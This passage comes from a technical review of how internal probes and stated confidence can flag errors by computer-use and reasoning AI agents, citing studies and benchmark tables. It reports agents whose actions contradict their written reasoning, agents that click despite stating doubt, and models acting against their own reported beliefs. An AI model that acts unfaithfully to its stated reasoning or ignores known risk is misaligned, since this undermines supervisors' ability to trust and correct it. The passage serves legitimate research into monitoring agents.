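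The best-known design uses the labels "true" and "false". Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took true sentences from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. They fed the sentences to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B and recorded the activations of five layers. Their classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that outputs the probability that a sentence is true.

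SAPLMA worked best on the 20th of OPT-6.7B's 32 layers, where it classified 71% of the sentences correctly on average, from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. Accuracy fell to 64% on the last layer, which Azaria and Mitchell had expected to be used mainly for predicting the next token. As a check, they trained the same kind of network on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model. That network reached 54%, barely better than guessing, so SAPLMA probably did not rely on wording alone.

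A semantic entropy probe learns from different labels, which mark whether a model's answers to a question vary a lot or a little in meaning. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had models answer trivia, reading-comprehension and biomedical questions, and stored one hidden state per question. They then sampled ten more answers to each question, and a second model grouped these answers by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other. From the groups they computed semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly across more meanings. They split the questions into high and low entropy and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) to predict this label from the hidden state. The trained probe estimates from one hidden state whether ten sampled answers would have disagreed.

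This doesn't require knowing the right answers. The probe predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. It worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Reading the probe at that point is more useful for an agent, because a supervisor could learn of the agent's doubt before it commits to an explanation of the icon.

Kumar and colleagues applied both SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes to interface clicks, using an average of the last layer's hidden states. They describe their semantic entropy probe only as a logistic regression on the hidden state and don't say what it was trained to predict. If it was trained to predict whether clicks were correct, it is in effect a simpler SAPLMA.

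### Distance from familiar examples

The Mahalanobis distance indicates how unusual a hidden state is. The researcher takes a reference set of hidden states, for instance from clicks known to be right, and computes their average μ and their covariance matrix C, which records how widely they spread in each direction. For a new hidden state h, the squared distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix scales each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. If h is 3 units from the average in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, that adds 9 to the total. In an independent direction where the standard deviation is 10, the same 3 units add 0.09.

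The plain distance works poorly on clicks. Across 16 combinations of four models and four sets of clicks, Kumar and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.58, close to guessing and sometimes worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) adapted a relative version to models that generate text. This version subtracts the distance to a broader background set, which removes whatever makes a hidden state unusual in general and leaves what makes it unlike the reference set. The relative distance reached AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.86 and outperformed the plain distance in all 16 combinations.

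*Rainproof* (2022) also points out that the formula assumes familiar examples form one cluster, but the hidden states of text generators form several. For example, an agent's hidden states for familiar text menus and phone screens might form two separate clusters. An unfamiliar screen halfway between them would be close to the overall average, so the formula would rate it as familiar.

Even a perfect distance score would measure unfamiliarity, not error. In the rare video editor, every click might get a high score, including the correct ones. A click on an icon that looks just like the usual archive icon but deletes the footage might get a low score.

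### Testing a probe on new material

A probe with thousands of inputs can memorise its training examples, so researchers always test it on other examples. The test shows more when those examples differ more from the training set. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about a particular topic, such as cities. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which examines the limits of such probes, describes the aim as making the probe independent of specific topics.

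Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probe with one trained directly on right and wrong answers. On held-out questions from the same dataset, the two were about equally good at spotting wrong answers. On datasets that neither probe was trained on, the semantic entropy probe scored 8 to 11 points higher in AUROC (on a scale of 100) for the three small models giving short answers. The lead was smaller in some tests of larger models. They suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects the model is weak in, which doesn't help once the subjects change.

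Semantic entropy probes can take shortcuts too. One dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can't vary much in meaning. The Llama-2-7B probe scored very high on it even from early layers, and Kossen and colleagues think it had only learned to recognise such questions. To check that the probe tracked uncertainty elsewhere, they gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of high entropy also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

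*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains SAPLMA and other probes on statements in their original form and applies them to transformed versions. It reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. Such a probe could fail in an unfamiliar editor, where a supervisor would want it most.

The evidence on clicks doesn't show whether a probe trained on one set of software works on another, because Kumar and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same agent and the same click dataset. They left transfer across agents and datasets for later work. The ranking of methods was fairly stable when only the dataset changed, which helps a developer decide which kind of probe to train.

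### Probes over a whole run

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tried to predict from hidden states whether an entire run would succeed, since a task can fail even when an individual click is right. Their agents worked in text, with no screen. In each of up to ten turns, the agent wrote a thought and a command, and the environment returned the result. The study used 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python problems, all of which a program could check.

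Latent Trajectory Dynamics, one of two predictors built from the hidden states, uses 28 measurements of how the hidden state moves during a run. One of them, path efficiency, is the distance between the first and last states divided by the total distance travelled. It is 1 if the state moves in a straight line and near 0 if the state moves around and ends up back near its starting point.

The Action Representation Probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each command and averages these states over the run. It reduces the average to 64 numbers and applies a logistic regression. Mammen and colleagues left out the final "submit" command so that the probe couldn't learn from how a run ended.

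The simpler of the two baselines was the average token probability, rescaled to match success rates. The stronger one, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses 48 measurements of how token probabilities change over the run. The AUROCs were:

| Model and tasks | Runs that succeeded | Token probability | HTC | Trajectory dynamics | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
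| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
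| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe beat HTC in eight of the nine settings, often by a clear margin. Trajectory dynamics beat HTC in only five, so the claim that both internal methods consistently outperform the baselines overstates how well trajectory dynamics performed.

Average token probability barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones in several settings, yet it often had the lowest calibration error. For DeepSeek on Python, its AUROC was 0.520, where 0.5 is chance, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.002. The ECE was low because, after rescaling, nearly every run received a probability close to the overall success rate.

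Each probe was trained and tested on the same model and the same kind of task. Mammen and colleagues report no test of a probe trained on SQL runs and applied to Bash runs, let alone to clicks on a screen. They also didn't ask the agents how confident they were, so the table doesn't show whether hidden states are a better guide than stated confidence.

Averaging over all the commands in a run produces a result only after the run ends, which is too late to protect the footage in the editor. Mammen and colleagues propose applying the probe before each command executes, which would take less than 0.05 milliseconds, but they report results only for complete runs.

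### Whether the model believes what a probe reads

Azaria and Mitchell write that their classifier reveals what the model "believes". They argue that a model needs some internal record of truth to predict text well, since a writer who has just stated a falsehood is more likely to then correct it. They also explain how a model could write something and then register it as false. The model commits to one word at a time, and after "Pluto is the smallest" few true endings remain. GPT-4 finished the sentence with "dwarf planet", which is wrong. An agent that has written "This is probably the" is in a similar position, because it now has to name some function for the icon.

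This may be what happens, but a probe's accuracy is weak evidence for it, because the probe learns from labelled failures that the model doesn't have when it answers in words. SAPLMA learned from at least 4,626 labelled sentences for each topic. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7B directly, the prompt contained three or five labelled examples, and the model scored about 54%. The gap between that score and SAPLMA's 71% may reflect hidden knowledge that prompting failed to bring out, the value of several thousand labels, or both.

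To click on a tiny icon in a crowded toolbar, an agent has to represent the icon's size and the crowding in its hidden state. A probe trained on many labelled clicks can learn from the labels that such clicks often miss. Similarly, a driving instructor who has watched hundreds of learners knows which junction catches them out, even when the learner approaching it feels no doubt. The probe's score may therefore be accurate and useful without measuring the agent's own confidence.

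One way to test for this is to train a second classifier on facts about the click, such as the size of the icon and the name of the application. If it does as well as the probe, the results are not evidence of an internal sense of doubt. Mammen and colleagues' comparison is fairer than most in one respect. HTC used the same labelled runs and the same type of classifier as the action probe, so the labels alone can't explain the probe's lead. Hidden states contain more information about success than token probabilities do, although some of it may only reflect how hard the task is.

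Semantic entropy labels avoid much of the problem because they come from the model's own answers, but they measure only how much those answers vary in meaning. If all ten sampled answers are that an icon "compresses the media" and the icon actually deletes everything, semantic entropy is zero. A semantic entropy probe should then indicate no uncertainty, which would be accurate but wouldn't warn the user about the error. A probe trained on mistakes might still flag it. Since the two probes can give different results for the same click even when both work correctly, a claim about an agent's internal confidence needs to name the measure used.

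A readable signal also doesn't have to affect what the agent does. The action probe reads the last layer at the final token of a command. By then the command is complete, and the last layer's output at that token is used directly only to predict the next token. The same information may exist earlier in the network, where it could influence the action, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it does. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this for stated confidence. The equivalent test for agents is to steer the hidden state and see whether the agent still clicks.

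If a probe with a good record estimates a 70% chance that clicking the film icon is wrong, a supervisor should stop the agent, even if the agent's trace reads "This is probably the compress icon". The hedge may still be faithful to the agent's own confidence, because the probe's estimate draws on many earlier mistakes and the agent had only the icon to go on.

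## How reasoning settles the action

Most computer-use agents write a thought before they act, and the model uses that thought as part of its input when it produces the action. A click's probability measured at that point is therefore conditional on the thought. It can be close to 1 even if the thought contains a hedge, because "This is probably the compress icon, so I'll click it" leaves little doubt about what the agent will do next.

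### The sum over thoughts

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, describe a step of a phone or desktop agent as two draws in a row. The model draws a thought given the screen, then an action given the screen and the thought. To get the overall probability of an action, one multiplies the two probabilities for each possible thought and adds up the results:

p(a | s) = Σ p(z | s) p(a | s, z)

Here s is the screen (with the instruction and the history), z is the thought and a is the action. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses the same sum for reasoning models that answer questions. The paper points out that one sampled trace doesn't show how much support an answer has across all the traces the model could have written.

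Suppose the agent in the video editor might have any of three thoughts about the film icon:

| Thought | Probability of the thought | Probability of a click after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It compresses the media" | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.490 |
| "It deletes the media" | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| "Unsure, try it" | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 |

The products add up to 0.686, the overall probability of a click. But if the agent happens to write "unsure, try it", a developer who then reads the click's probability gets 0.95, even though the agent has learned nothing more about the icon. This is close to the 0.98 that follows "it compresses the media", so the click's probability barely distinguishes an openly doubtful thought from a confident one.

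The overall click probability isn't a reliable measure of doubt about the icon either. A more cautious agent might have the same three thoughts with the same frequencies, but usually ask the user when it is unsure, so that it clicks with a probability of only 0.05 after that thought. Its overall click probability would be 0.506. The two agents know equally little about the icon, and the difference of 0.18 comes entirely from what they do when they are unsure. A supervisor can learn more about how the model interprets the icon from how often each thought occurs.

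Nobody can sum over every possible trace, but a developer can estimate how often the agent clicks by sampling the whole step repeatedly, including the thought. In twenty samples, the original agent would click about fourteen times. If the developer kept the thought "unsure, try it" fixed and sampled only the action, the agent would click about nineteen times.

### Holding the thought fixed

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, made this comparison on phone tasks. They sampled each of 3,438 recorded steps 512 times for every model and setting, using Qwen3-VL-8B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B. They counted clicks close to one another as the same decision so that a few pixels of scatter wouldn't affect the measure.

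The agents' decisions varied more when they wrote a new thought for each sample than when they acted without one. When the researchers inserted the same thought each time and sampled only the action, nearly all the samples for most steps gave the same decision. Much of the variation therefore came from differences between the thoughts, and measuring uncertainty only after the thought was written would have missed it.

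Thinking helped on steps where an agent was erratic without it, but the extra variety hurt on steps where the agent was already steady. With one attempt per step, the agents did worse overall with thinking than without it, but with eight attempts, thinking made them more likely to get the step right at least once.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) examine why a finished thought would raise the probability of a wrong action as readily as that of a right one. They tested vision-language models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, so their results concern answers rather than clicks. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

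On MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, while the ranking score of its answer probabilities fell from 0.432 to 0.219. A version of the model that its developers had trained to reason reached 80.3% accuracy, but its score was 0.011, so its probabilities were nearly useless for spotting its mistakes.

Welch and colleagues argue that the model usually reaches a conclusion in its trace before it begins the answer, which makes the answer easy to predict from the trace whether or not the conclusion is right. To test this, they masked every mention of the final answer in the trace and measured the probability of the same answer again. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions about photos, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens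 raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, random masking badly damaged the score, probably because it broke up the calculation, so the test is harder to interpret there.

Agreement between ten complete samples, each with its own trace, mostly avoided the problem. On MathVista, its score rose from 0.345 to 0.684 when the model reasoned. The sum over thoughts would suggest this result, since complete samples also vary the thought. But on photos of pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the score fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

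The last words of a trace may matter most. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) studied a small Qwen model on school maths problems. The model answered 14% of the problems correctly when its own solution was cut off after two steps, 27% after three steps, and 56% with the complete solution, so the steps helped while the model was writing them. But when the model was given a finished solution to read, it mostly followed the stated answer and did not retrace the steps. If agents behave similarly, "so I'll click it" would largely determine the click, and the "probably" a few words earlier would have little effect.

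### Beliefs and values in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model makes bad moves because it misjudges its situation or because it fails to act on a correct judgment. The test takes place in a grid world, a toy environment in which an agent moves between the squares of a small map.

The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a nine-by-nine text map. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal by moving left, right, up or down. If it moved into a wall, it stayed where it was. It could see the whole map and was told whether it was carrying the key. The main analysis covers 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. The model reasoned before each move, and for comparison the researchers also made it choose a move without reasoning.

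The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They used probes to read its position, the key and the door from hidden states just before and just after the reasoning, and they asked it questions in separate prompts, such as whether the square to its left was a wall. They inferred how much the model valued each situation from its moves, assuming that it tended to move towards situations it valued more.

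With beliefs and values in hand, one can calculate regret, which is the value an agent loses by not choosing the best action. Okcu and colleagues split it into two parts, R and I:

Δ = R + I

R = (average value of the best single action) − (average value of the action taken)

I = (average value if the agent knew the situation before acting) − (average value of the best single action)

Each average weights each possible situation by how likely the agent believes it is. R, the belief-action gap, is the loss from the agent acting against its own beliefs. I, the value of perfect information, is the loss from not knowing which situation it is in.

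Suppose the agent gives a 70% chance that the film icon compresses the media and a 30% chance that it deletes them. A click is worth 10 if the icon compresses and −50 if it deletes, while asking the user is worth 8 either way. On average, a click is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. An agent that knew what the icon did would click if it compresses and ask if it deletes, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. If the uncertain agent clicks anyway, R is 8 − (−8) = 16 and I is 9.4 − 8 = 1.4, so nearly all the regret comes from ignoring the uncertainty rather than from the uncertainty itself.

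In the grid world, the averages over all 3,194 decisions were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the belief read by the probes | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its estimated beliefs more closely, although those beliefs had become vaguer. In situations absent from their training data, the probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The belief-action gap fell in those situations too, from 0.316 to 0.199.

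I would not read much into the exact size of the gap, because it depends on the inferred values, which are unreliable.

In new situations, the value model correctly predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Moves tend to look more consistent when the value model predicts them better, so some of the fall in R may come from the better fit.

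### When the move settles

To follow a decision as it formed, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points and forced the model to choose a move at each. This part of the study covers 1,276 decisions, with a median trace of 1,480 tokens. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 over the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they counted only points before the trace first mentioned any candidate move, so the model wasn't simply repeating a move it had already written down.

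They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move stops changing. Its median position was 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, they also found a sentence in which the model committed to the move in words. In 99.87% of these, the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. They counted such a sentence only if no later sentence mentioned a different move, which probably makes the gap look longer than it is.

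Nobody can observe commitment as it happens, because it depends on what the model does later. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed again 9% of the time. A supervisor who stopped the reasoning as soon as the probability was high would sometimes get a different move from the one the agent would have made.

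The model's reports about the map changed little as its move settled. In 45 decisions with reports from both before and after commitment, the reports' accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.0%, and their entropy fell slightly, from 0.392 to 0.336 bits. In the decisions with reports, the preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one report became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of these cases. Sometimes the preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one while all six reports stayed correct.

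In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked in a separate prompt, that the way was blocked. These are the study's closest examples of an agent acting against what it knows. But the researchers picked them from a small set of failures, and the question may have led the model to check something it had not used when it chose the move.

Changing the text of the reasoning changed the move. When the researchers paired the map from one decision with the reasoning from another, the move from the reasoning's original decision had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the map's original decision had 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence stating that the second-choice move was correct made the model switch in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or above. Adding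 a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing the hidden states had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the hidden states of the last twelve reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases, even though the researchers could predict from these same hidden states how settled the model's decision was.

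Other studies put the decision at different points. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model's hidden states to predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering those states reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can decline to act. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe did no better than a text-only baseline, but at the end its AUROC jumped to 0.976.

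Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A model has little to decide when a request for today's weather clearly needs a tool, but it has to work out a route through a maze. The methods may also contribute, because a forced choice and a trained probe may not detect a decision at the same moment. There is no good reason yet to expect an agent facing an unfamiliar icon to settle on a click at any particular point in its reasoning.

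### From the grid to software

In the grid world, the researchers know the true situation, the result of every move and the best move, so they can tell a wrong belief from a poor choice. This is much harder in ordinary software, where a wrong click could come from either.

The study establishes that a language model can become nearly certain of an action while its reported knowledge of the situation hardly improves. Computer-use agents run on similar models and also reason in text before they act, so the same thing could well happen to them. How often it happens is another matter, because several features of the grid are unlike an editor:

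- The map shows every wall and the model knows what "up" does. The function of the film icon isn't on the screen at all.
- Walking into a wall wastes one move, but deleting footage may be permanent.
- The model must always move. It can't ask, inspect a square or stop.
- The traces are long, while an agent may write only a sentence or two before a click. Commitment came at 32% of the way through the shortest quarter of traces and at 60% through the longest, so the timing depends on length.

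The results also come from one model on one map. A closer test would use a purpose-built editor whose icons have functions known only to the researchers, and would force the agent to act at several points in its reasoning.

### Thoughts that don't match the action

Studies of phone agents have looked at a simpler question, whether the agent does what it has just written that it will do. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another*, compared both the thought and the action with a correct action recorded in the dataset. This gives four outcomes:

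| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thought implies the correct action | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Thought implies a different action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

If the agent writes that it will click the film icon, which is the right control, but clicks Render instead, the step is an execution gap. The category therefore includes ordinary grounding errors.

Dong and colleagues tested six agents on three datasets. Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of the 18 agent-dataset pairs. The widest execution gap was 21.75% of steps, for GUI-Owl-7B on a set of Chinese apps, where its reasoning gap was 2.88%. AgentCPM-GUI-8B had the opposite pattern on the same apps, with an execution gap of 2.28% and a reasoning gap of 8.13%. The researchers suspect that training on Chinese interfaces taught this agent shortcuts from screen to action that bypass the thought.

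Larger models had smaller gaps, but in UI-TARS, tested at 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, the execution gap was still above 10% at the largest size. The paper's separate results for the 7-billion-parameter versions on the same dataset show gaps of about 9%, which doesn't fit a steady fall with size, so the exact figure for the largest model is uncertain.

The researchers used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents under test, to decide which action a thought implied. Its answers matched those of human judges on 77% to 94% of the examples, so its error rate is often as large as the gaps it was used to measure. It was also given the screenshot, so it could produce the right action even when the thought was vague. If the agent being tested then took the wrong action, the step would count as an execution gap.

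Some mismatches are also rather technical. In one example of a reasoning gap, the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then correctly pressed the phone's own back key instead. Its thought counted as wrong because it described a click, although going back was the right idea.

Qu and colleagues used 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B to measure how accuracy differed when the agent's action did not match its reasoning. Three other models read each thought and voted on the action it implied. The agent's action was correct 73.7% of the time when it agreed with the vote and 18.3% of the time when it did not. In a sample of 108 inconsistent steps, 61% had the wrong type of action, such as a swipe instead of a click, and 37% had the right type but the wrong target.

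The judges' inconsistency flags are strongly linked with failure, but the judges almost certainly flagged too many steps, at 25%. On a hand-picked test set, they caught 95% of the inconsistent steps but also flagged 16% of the consistent ones. If those rates held across the 10,000 steps, only about 12% of the steps would really be inconsistent, and more than half the flags would be false alarms.

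Mismatches also occur in newer agents. Cai and colleagues trained two agents from the same version of Qwen3.5-9B and compared them on the judgeable steps of a phone dataset. The first, trained with an ordinary reward for correct actions, followed its stated plan 83.71% of the time. The second, also trained to carry out its correct plans, did so 89.74% of the time. In one example, the researchers gave both agents the same thought, a plan to tap a visible plus button. The first agent issued a command to launch the app instead, and the second tapped the button.

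### A mismatch is not ignored doubt

All these studies compare the action with the action the agent said it intended. Whether the agent had doubts is a separate matter, and the two can come apart in either direction:

| Thought about the film icon | Action | Matches the thought? | Goes ahead despite stated doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It compresses the media, so I'll click it" | Clicks the icon | Yes | No |
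| "It compresses the media, so I'll click it" | Clicks Render | No | No |
| "I'm not sure what it does, but I'll try it" | Clicks the icon | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not sure what it does, so I'll check the tooltip" | Clicks the icon | No | Yes |

An agent that writes "I'm not sure what it does, but I'll try it" about an icon and then clicks it has done what it said it would. If the icon is the right one, the step counts as ideal in Dong and colleagues' scheme. An agent could therefore score 100% for consistency while clicking every icon it had doubts about.

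The scoring methods also tend to remove doubt before they compare anything. Dong and colleagues reduce each thought to its single most likely action, so "probably the compress icon" and "definitely the compress icon" are treated the same. Cai and colleagues' rules for selecting training examples exclude plans that are ambiguous or can't be checked. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) gives ambiguous thoughts a neutral score, which neither rewards nor penalises the action that follows. To count how often agents ignore their own doubt, an evaluator would have to keep the hedge, judge its strength, and record whether the agent checked, asked or clicked.

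## Stated and internal confidence compared on interface clicks

Few studies have compared an agent's stated and internal confidence on the same clicks. The largest is ARGUS, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues published in June 2026. It measures how well different doubt scores separate an agent's wrong clicks from its right ones. It covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have all released newer models since.

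### How ARGUS tests a click

The agent gets a screenshot and an instruction that specifies a target, and it returns one position. Kumar and colleagues tested four agents with downloadable weights. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are general vision-language models, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B specialize in locating controls. Each agent completed four sets of click tasks: ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro, and two desktop software sets, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision. Across the 16 combinations of agent and test set, accuracy ranged from 15.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on UI-Vision to 95.5% for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-V2.

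For every item, the researchers recorded the agent's most likely click, five sampled clicks, three clicks made after rewording the instruction, and three after slightly altering the image, for instance by adding noise. From these records and the model's internals, they computed 27 uncertainty scores. Three are self-assessments: a confidence number given with the click, another given in a second turn, and P(True). Five use hidden states: SAPLMA, a semantic entropy probe, and three versions of the Mahalanobis distance.

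The researchers trained the probes on a fifth of the clicks and used the rest for testing. They repeated this with 50 random splits and averaged the results. Widening every target's box by 5 or 10 pixels didn't change which score won in any of the 16 combinations, so clicks that landed just outside a button don't explain the results.

### Results for the open models

Each entry below gives the AUROC of the best hidden-state score, followed by that of the best self-assessment:

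| Agent | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.817 / 0.668 | 0.883 / 0.682 | 0.786 / 0.719 | 0.815 / 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.764 / 0.633 | 0.889 / 0.654 | 0.838 / 0.674 | 0.834 / 0.671 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.762 / 0.601 | 0.877 / 0.582 | 0.863 / 0.635 | 0.818 / 0.598 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.843 / 0.535 | 0.881 / 0.620 | 0.820 / 0.580 | 0.796 / 0.517 |

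The hidden-state score performed better in all 16 comparisons. Its smallest lead was 0.067, for the small Qwen model on OSWorld-G, and its largest was 0.308, for POINTS on ScreenSpot-V2.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much a supervisor would gain by rejecting the most doubtful clicks, up to half of them. A score of 0 is equivalent to random rejection, and 1 is perfect. For UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro, SAPLMA scored 0.809 and the best self-assessment scored 0.223.

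A hidden-state score was the best of the 27 scores in 13 of the 16 combinations, and self-assessment was never the best. In the other three combinations, the best score was either the average entropy of the output tokens or a score that combines token probability with agreement between samples.

### Labels, family size and P(True)

The comparison favours the probes in one obvious way, because they learn from labelled clicks and the self-assessments don't.

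The probability of the agent's whole output, a score that needs no labels, also beats the best self-assessment in all 16 combinations. On average, the best self-assessment has an AUROC of 0.630, the output probability 0.747 and SAPLMA 0.826. So about three fifths of SAPLMA's lead over the best self-assessment can be achieved without labels. The rest could come from the labels, from extra information in the hidden states, or from both.

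The probes also seem to need few labels. When Kumar and colleagues varied the share of ScreenSpot-Pro clicks used for training from a tenth (about 158 clicks) to a half, the best AUROC for UI-TARS stayed between 0.877 and 0.885. But a user working in an unfamiliar application, such as a new video editor, has no labelled clicks from it to train a probe on.

The table may also favor hidden-state scores because it takes the best of five of them but the best of only three self-assessments, and more attempts tend to produce a higher maximum. This matters little, because SAPLMA alone, chosen in advance, still beats the best self-assessment every time.

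Hidden states do less well when each family is judged by the average of its scores instead of the best one. The family still beats self-assessment in all 16 combinations, but it is the best of the seven families in only one, because the plain Mahalanobis distance is close to useless. (Kumar and colleagues say the family also wins most combinations on this measure, but their own averages contradict this.) The result therefore supports particular scores, mainly the two probes and the relative Mahalanobis distance. A developer who picked a hidden-state method at random might do worse than with token probabilities.

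Counting P(True) as verbalized confidence has the opposite effect. Kumar and colleagues do this although the score comes from output probabilities. P(True) was the best self-assessment in 9 of the 16 combinations. Without it, the average AUROC of the best self-assessment falls from 0.630 to about 0.58, so the numbers the agents actually wrote were even weaker than the table suggests.

### Self-assessment in specialist agents

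The specialists were worse at assessing their own clicks. The average AUROC of the best self-assessment was 0.693 for the small Qwen model, 0.658 for the large one, 0.604 for UI-TARS and 0.563 for POINTS. The best hidden-state score hardly differed between models, averaging 0.825 to 0.835. An obvious reading is that training an agent to click makes it worse at judging its clicks but leaves its hidden states just as informative.

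That reading is only partly right. The cleanest comparison is between UI-TARS and the small Qwen model it started from. The AUROC of P(True) was much lower for UI-TARS, by 0.131 to 0.215 across the four datasets, but the written numbers did not get much worse. The AUROC of the number given with the click changed by between −0.005 and +0.061, and that of the number given in a second turn rose on every dataset, by up to 0.163.

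The same split appears in the averages. The confidence number given with the click has an average AUROC of 0.598 for UI-TARS, 0.597 for the two general models together, and 0.480 for POINTS, which is slightly worse than guessing. POINTS comes from a different base model, though, so its specialist training may not be the reason for its low score.

Shi and colleagues suspected that UI-TARS had become worse at following question prompts, which might also explain why P(True) worked less well for it. A true-or-false question about a finished click is quite unlike the instructions such an agent is trained on. Whatever the cause, we can't infer from ARGUS that specialist training generally harms stated confidence, because it covers only two specialists and their results conflict.

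### GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Eight scores are available for the closed models. Two are confidence numbers the model states, either with the click or in a second turn. The other six measure agreement between repeated clicks, including clicks after a reworded instruction or an altered image. P(True) isn't one of the eight, so stated confidence here means only the numbers the model wrote.

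Each entry gives the AUROC of the best agreement score, followed by that of the better confidence number:

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.798 / 0.618 | 0.735 / 0.711 | 0.674 / 0.770 | 0.715 / 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.508 / 0.648 | 0.731 / 0.695 | 0.616 / 0.549 | 0.651 / 0.520 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.875 / 0.966 | 0.775 / 0.856 | 0.821 / 0.880 | 0.791 / 0.740 |

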